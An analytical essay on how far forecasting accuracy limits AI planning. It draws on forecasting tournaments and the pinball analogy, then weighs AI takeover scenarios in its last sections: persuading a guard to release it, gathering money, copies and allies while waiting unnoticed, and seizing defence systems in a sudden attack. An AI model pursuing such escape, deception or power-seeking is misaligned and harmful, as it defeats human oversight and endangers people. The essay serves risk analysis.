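Forecasting tournaments show more directly how close people are to the limit of foresight. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They argue that these events have a high irreducible error, the part of a forecast's error that nobody can remove, and that trained people have almost no other error left. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

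A formula makes the idea clearer. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out, an event has a probability p, and a forecaster gives it a probability q. If we score forecasts by the square of their error, the average penalty is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can reduce only the second part. If a candidate has a 60% chance of winning, a perfect forecaster says 60% and gets an average penalty of 0.24. One who says 70% gets 0.25, and one who says 90% gets 0.33. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that good human forecasters are already like the one who says 70%, so even a perfect AI could hardly beat them.

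They published this in 2025, when AI was clearly worse at forecasting than the best people. It has since roughly caught up. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. The AI team trailed by 20.0 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.3 in spring 2026 and 0.3 that summer. The summer gap could easily be chance. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

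The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result from July 2026. On the institute's own test, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. For the first time, an AI system also ranked above them on prediction-market questions, which tend to need more judgement than questions about economic data or share prices.

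Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this comparison uses human forecasts from 2024, made by people who mostly worked alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that its human baseline is getting old. Another objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and Good Judgment says nobody has checked whether the current leading systems do something similar.

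Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast decisions about American interest rates about as well as the market. Superforecasters had done better. In September 2025, for example, they gave a 100% chance of a cut, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. However, one correct forecast can't show that 100% was a better estimate than 92%, and someone who often says 100% will eventually be wrong.

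The Metaculus contest avoids the problem of the old baseline, since the professionals answered the same questions in the same season. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives a plausible explanation for AI's progress. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He now thinks that human forecasters often substitute judgement for research they don't have time to do. In half an hour, a model can do research that would take him a week. For one question, the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

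So Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, but a tie is hard to interpret. We should see one if people and AI have both reached the limit, but also, for a short time, if AI is on its way past us. If AI scores stay level with the professionals' for another two or three years while models keep improving at everything else, that will be good evidence for a limit.

Some evidence already suggests that individual forecasters haven't reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment points out that teams of superforecasters consistently beat individuals, which couldn't happen if the individuals had only irreducible error left. Researchers could test the best teams and AI systems the same way, by averaging the teams' forecasts with the AI systems'. If the average were much more accurate than either, neither would be at the limit.

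### Forecasts that a planner needs

The questions in these contests are mostly about what will happen. A planner has to know what would happen *if* it did something, and AI seems to be worse at that. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts Alexander spoke to thought AI had probably improved since then but was still worse than top superforecasters.

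A correct answer can still mislead a planner if it describes a correlation rather than an effect, like the link between discounts and departing customers in the warranty shop's records. Researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation, to find out whether AI can tell the two apart. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens differently, which nobody can do with a real election.

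Forecasters also do badly on some subjects that matter a lot to planners. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Better forecasting could clearly have reduced that error, but the error suggests that it is risky for a human or machine to rely on a plan that depends on what technology will exist in five years.

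### Short plans with feedback

Heninger describes how expert pinball players catch the ball with a flipper, hold it still, and aim for a ramp that scores points and brings the ball back. This keeps the ball out of the chaotic part of the table, so they never have to look more than one shot ahead and don't try to predict twelve bounces.

The error formula explains why this works. Each time a player sees where the ball is, the error shrinks back to d and starts growing again. Suppose a player can locate the ball to within 0.1 millimetres and nudge it after every bounce. Without nudging, the player could predict only about three bounces. With nudging, the error never gets much above half a millimetre, and the game can go on for as long as the player likes. The player's horizon only has to be longer than the time between corrections.

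Several people made this point in reply to Heninger and Johnson. One argued that intelligence is less about predicting the world than about pushing it towards the results you want, and that people cope with unpredictable weather by building things that work in any weather. AI Impacts also expects planners to make their surroundings more predictable where they can, as engineers do when they put a train on rails.

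Short plans work very well for cyberattacks. Engineers design computers to be predictable, and an attacker usually learns within seconds whether a step has worked. The models that beat AISI's Zero Energy range tested their guesses as they went.

Conversation provides feedback too, since the persuader learns something about the listener from every reply. The reward model that made chatbots more persuasive in Hackenburg's experiments picked the best message at each turn without planning the conversation. A romance scam can last for months, but each day the scammer only has to remember what the victim has said and choose something that will keep them talking.

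Small advantages can also add up. A casino can't predict a single spin of the roulette wheel, but it reliably makes money because it has a slight edge on every bet. Suppose an AI wins 55% of its contests with people, such as negotiations, share trades or attempts to break into computer systems. It has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 contests, and a better than 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. If it can use what it wins to compete more often, it may become powerful even if a clever person could understand every plan it makes. Barak and Edelman's argument doesn't rule this out, because the AI's advantage is in short-term work, where they expect AI to be strongest.

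Their best reply is that people will also have short-term AI, which might eliminate the AI's advantage in each contest. That depends on whether everyone has equally good tools and uses them. A bank probably will, but a pensioner on the phone to a scammer probably won't.

### When feedback isn't enough

The casino also depends on being able to survive individual losses. If a single failure would expose an AI and get it switched off, it has to succeed every time, and small risks build up as they do in a long cyberattack. With a 99% chance of success at each step, it would get through 100 steps only 37% of the time. Feedback helps an AI recover from some mistakes, but a guard who has become suspicious may never trust it again.

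Other people also get feedback. One commenter replied to Heninger and Johnson that a small push can have large effects in a chaotic system, but anyone who watches and corrects for it can cancel it out, even if they are less intelligent than whoever is pushing. People can also deliberately make themselves harder to predict, for example by scheduling a guard's rounds at random. And if an AI has to keep adjusting its influence over somebody, that influence may fade when they stop talking to it. Another commenter suggested that a retreat in the countryside might be enough to make it fade. Persuasion declined in the months after Hackenburg's experiments, which suggests that the idea of fading influence is at least partly right.

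The catastrophe stories differ in how much foresight they require:

| Story | Would short plans with feedback be enough? |
|---|---|
| An AI breaks into thousands of poorly defended computers | Yes, since most failures cost little |
| An AI earns money online and hires people | Yes |
| An AI finds one person to mix vials of DNA | Yes for finding the person, but the design might have to work first time |
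| An AI gradually becomes an adviser that officials rely on | Mostly, though one discovered lie could end it |
| An AI talks one particular guard into releasing it | Perhaps, if it has months and the guard stays willing to talk |
| An AI attacks everywhere at once, before anybody can react | Only in part, because it can't rehearse how the world will respond |
| One remark sets off a long chain of events that ends in disaster | No |

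A plan near the top of the table can run for years without anyone having to foresee events that far ahead. An AI with a long-term goal, perhaps picked up in training, could collect money, copies of itself and useful allies, because these help with almost any goal. It could then wait for an opportunity without needing to know in advance what it would be.

The sudden attack is the hardest scenario to judge. It might be over in a few days, so the AI wouldn't need to predict the distant future. But it would need to predict how governments, companies and millions of frightened people would behave in a situation that has never happened before, and it might get only one attempt. It could reduce the uncertainty by practising parts of the attack, such as cutting off one company's communications, but each rehearsal would give people a chance to notice. It could also make the plan less dependent on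 how people respond, for example by first taking control of the systems they would use to organise a defence. That would require much more power at the start, which the AI would have to get by one of the slower routes.
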